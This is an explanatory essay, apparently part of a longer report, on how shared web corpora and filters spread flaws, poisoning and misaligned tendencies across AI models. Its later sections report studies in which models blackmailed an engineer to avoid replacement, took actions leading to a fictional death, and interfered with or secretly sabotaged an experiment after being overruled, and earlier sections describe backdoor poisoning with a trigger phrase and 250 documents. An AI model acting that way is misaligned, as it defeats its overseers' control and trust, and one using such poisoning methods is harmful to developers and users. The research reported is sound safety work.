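Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of the text that visitors add to web pages, such as comments, reaches a training corpus. They used pages from Common Crawl and the filters for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, and simulated the added text instead of posting it on real sites. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

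P(in corpus) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the text) × P(filters keep the page)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The last factor combines three filtering stages, which kept 29%, 40% and 47% of the pages that reached them. The result, 0.13%, is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3.

Another pipeline could give a very different result. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected text from an online service that feeds deliberately faulty material to AI crawlers. When they checked a sample by hand, about 70% of the text documents contained an error, such as a made-up fact or broken logic. They then ran the text through reconstructions of three public pipelines, along with unfiltered pages from Common Crawl:

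| Share of documents kept | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately faulty text | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

The C4 and FineWeb pipelines kept a larger share of the faulty text than of ordinary pages, partly because only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English. None of the pipelines removed text for being wrong. DCLM-Baseline's pipeline rejected nearly all of the faulty text, but it also rejected nearly all of a sample of genuine technical documentation.

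Zhang and colleagues also found a real case of such text in a released corpus. Some website owners run programs that trap AI crawlers in an endless series of meaningless pages. Common Crawl captured 36 pages from one of these traps in two of its 2025 crawls, and one of those pages is in FineWeb.

### How different filters limit the spread

An example with invented numbers shows how much different filters can help. Suppose 1,000 web pages each contain a different mistake, such as telling readers to turn a radiator valve the wrong way. Common Crawl captures 500 of the pages, and a developer's filters keep 100 of those. The model learns 80 of the 100 remaining mistakes, and post-training removes 30 of those, so the finished model makes 50.

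Now suppose that a second developer's model also ends up with 50 of the mistakes. If a page is in both corpora, assume that each model has a 50% chance of ending up with its mistake, independently of the other. The number of mistakes the two models have in common then depends on how many pages their corpora share:

| What the developers share | Pages in both corpora | Mistakes in both models | Chance that a mistake in one model is also in the other |
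|---|---|---|---|
| The crawl and the filters | 100 | 25 | 50% |
| The crawl, with partly different filters | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| The crawl, with unrelated filters | 20 | 5 | 10% |
| Nothing, because each has its own crawl | 10 | 2.5 | 5% |

The second row assumes twice as much overlap as unrelated filters would produce, which is roughly what Su and colleagues found for the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. With ten other developers, a mistake in the first model would reach an average of five of their models if all the developers used the same filters, two if their filters were partly different, and 0.5 if they shared nothing. Partly different filters therefore prevent more than half of the spread, but a mistake in one model is still four times as likely to be in another as it would be if their mistakes were independent.

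Assuming that models learn independently is probably too optimistic, since a mistake that is easy for one model to learn is likely to be easy for others. But models don't all learn the same things from the same text. In Chang and colleagues' refusal experiment, even models trained in separate runs on the same data recipe had partly different weaknesses.

Using different filters helps much less when a mistake is widespread. Suppose a mistake appears on 30 pages, and each page has a 10% chance of entering a given corpus. If those chances are independent, the corpus will contain at least one such page with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Nearly every developer will have the mistake in their training data, even if their filters differ.

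Developers may also have good reasons to use the same filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes shared filters for content such as bioweapon protocols as an area of mutual interest, because no developer benefits from having that material in its training data. Sharing a good filter could make every model safer, but any dangerous text it misses would be more likely to reach all of them.

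### Text that someone has planted

People can also put flaws into training data on purpose. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) showed that outsiders could tamper with popular web-scale datasets. One weakness was that many of these datasets were not distributed as fixed copies, so their content could change after publication. The researchers examined ten datasets and proposed defences, including integrity checks for downloaded data. They knew of no real attack of this kind at the time.

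Since then, deliberately faulty text has reached the shared archive. In Common Crawl's crawls from the first half of 2026, Zhang and colleagues found 564 different documents from three sites that serve such text. The developers of the tools that generate the text ran all three sites, so this is not evidence that the practice is widespread.

A small amount of planted text may be enough to affect a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase. They chose this fairly harmless behaviour because it is easy to measure before post-training.

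The method failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. A developer therefore can't rely on a huge corpus to dilute planted text, and the same documents could affect both a small model and a much larger one. But if the method needs a minimum number of documents, differences between filters could matter a lot. A pipeline that keeps half of the planted documents might let enough through to affect the model, while one that keeps a thousandth of them might not.

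Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted behaviour.

Graf and colleagues tested how simple post-training changes the effect of a different kind of planted text. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text, with 0.1% of the tokens coming from passages that favoured one company over a competitor. Before post-training, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a model that had not seen the passages. After post-training on ordinary instructions and safety examples, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%.

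The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after post-training, while the two largest kept less than 15%. If that trend continues, post-training might remove most of this sort of bias from large models. It may be less effective against behaviour that is triggered by a rare phrase, because the post-training examples are unlikely to contain that phrase.

### Writing about AI

Nearly every large web corpus contains science fiction, news and research about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model learns from this text how AI systems supposedly behave, and developers then train it to act as an AI assistant. Some researchers worry that the model will behave like the AI systems described in this text, a problem they call self-fulfilling misalignment. Separately trained models could all have this problem, because their developers use similar web text.

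In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave a model further training on documents about reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored), and the model became more likely to reward hack. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that such experiments are weak evidence about ordinary pretraining, because training on the documents separately makes them much more prominent than they would be mixed into a huge corpus, and because even simple post-training removed most of the effect.

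Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, answered the first objection by changing the pretraining corpus. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, mainly on text from the DCLM project. One learned from the ordinary text, and another from a version with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added stories, articles and other documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other.

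They then described situations to each model and had it choose between a good and a bad action for an AI. One set of questions covered the same situations as the added documents, and the other came from a textbook that they had not used for those documents. The table gives the share of bad choices before post-training:

| Training text | Same situations as the added documents | Textbook questions |
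|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The difference between the first two rows is the best evidence about shared web text. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the share of bad choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. But the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including neutral discussion of AI, so we can't attribute the difference to stories about evil machines alone. The researchers also trained only one model on each version of the corpus, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

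Adding documents about misbehaving AI had a smaller effect, and only on questions about the same situations. After post-training, the model trained on these documents made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may target bad behaviour more easily if the model was exposed to it early. The documents about well-behaved AI had a more lasting effect. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model that had been given them made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

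In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same kind of documents on a more capable model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy of the pretrained model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI and another on 230,000 about misbehaving AI. A third copy received neither set. All three then received the same training in reasoning.

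On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies differed in the expected direction, but by less than in the original study. The differences did not appear consistently in more realistic tests. In conversations, both copies with extra documents did at least as well as the third, and the one trained on documents about misbehaving AI sometimes did best. When the models worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks over many steps, their average scores did not differ significantly.

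This is evidence against a large, lasting effect from adding such documents late in training. It doesn't show how much the AI discussion in ordinary web text matters, because all three copies started from the same pretrained model, which had presumably already learned from that text. OpenAI also left out safety training, which could have strengthened or weakened the effect.

Anthropic has put more of the blame on web text. In tests, Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company attributing this to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, researchers ran a small version of the company's post-training on a smaller model, and harmful behaviour fell only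 slightly. They concluded that the behaviour came largely from the pretrained model and that post-training had failed to remove it. This result doesn't identify which text was responsible, and a model could also learn about blackmail from novels and news reports about people.

In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AI lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Anthropic has since changed its post-training, partly by teaching models to explain why some actions are better than others. The company reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in this test. One developer can apparently remove a tendency that others leave in place, at least in the situations it tests, even if the tendency comes from web text they all use.

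### The same scenario for models from several developers

Anthropic had also tested other companies' models in the 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which covered 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The models acted as agents in fictional companies, where they faced replacement or had a goal that conflicted with the company's. Anthropic deliberately left them no ethical way to achieve their goals, and said that models generally preferred ethical options when they had them.

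Models from every major developer in the study misbehaved at least some of the time. According to VentureBeat, leading models used blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs when they faced both a threat and a conflict of goals. Fortune (2025) reported that in the most extreme scenario, most of the models took actions that led to an executive's death.

Other models blackmailed far less often. *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* gives rates of 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9% for OpenAI's o3 and 1% for o4-mini. Anthropic had to adapt the scenario for these three, so their rates are not directly comparable with those of the other models. The report suggests that the two OpenAI models may have done better because their post-training taught them to consider safety rules before answering.

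In its summary of the study, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic concludes that the consistency across developers points to a fundamental risk rather than a quirk of one company's approach. That is reasonable, but shared text may not be the cause.

A newer study found a similar mixture of shared and distinctive behaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory. The model has objected to an experiment that would reduce another model's ability to report on itself, but the project's leader has decided to go ahead. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each model and counted how often it interfered without permission:

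| Developer | Runs with unauthorised interference, out of 20 | Runs in which the model hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 2; Opus 4.8: 5; Opus 4.5: 8; Sonnet 4.6: 11; Opus 4.6: 13 | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 5; GPT-5.5: 7 | None |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 8; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 19 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 11 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3: 3 | None |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4: 8 | None |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6: 11 | Kimi K2.6: 1 |

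Every model interfered at least twice, usually by pausing the experiment or changing its files and then telling the team. Almost all the hidden sabotage came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced data or rewrote code while presenting the experiment as normal. In this scenario, a second model from another developer would usually not have joined Gemini in hidden sabotage, although it might have interfered openly.

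The differences within one company were also large. Opus 4.7 interfered in 2 of 20 runs and Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20, and the 95% intervals do not overlap (3% to 30% and 43% to 82%). Anthropic's models presumably share much of their web text, so something else probably explains most of this gap, such as changes in post-training.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models. They had adjusted the scenario to bring out misbehaviour, mainly in Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a different version might have produced more misbehaviour in other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that the situation might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model's.

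Neither study can show that the corpus caused the shared behaviour. Researchers put all the models in a situation designed to encourage misbehaviour, and unrelated systems might respond to it in the same way. Developers also use similar post-training methods. Anthropic says that nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of conversations without tool use, and other companies' training may have had the same gap. Some models may also have learned from one another's outputs.

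A more direct test would run these scenarios on models trained with and without text about AI. Tice and colleagues have trained such a pair, but the models are not capable enough to use tools or work as agents.
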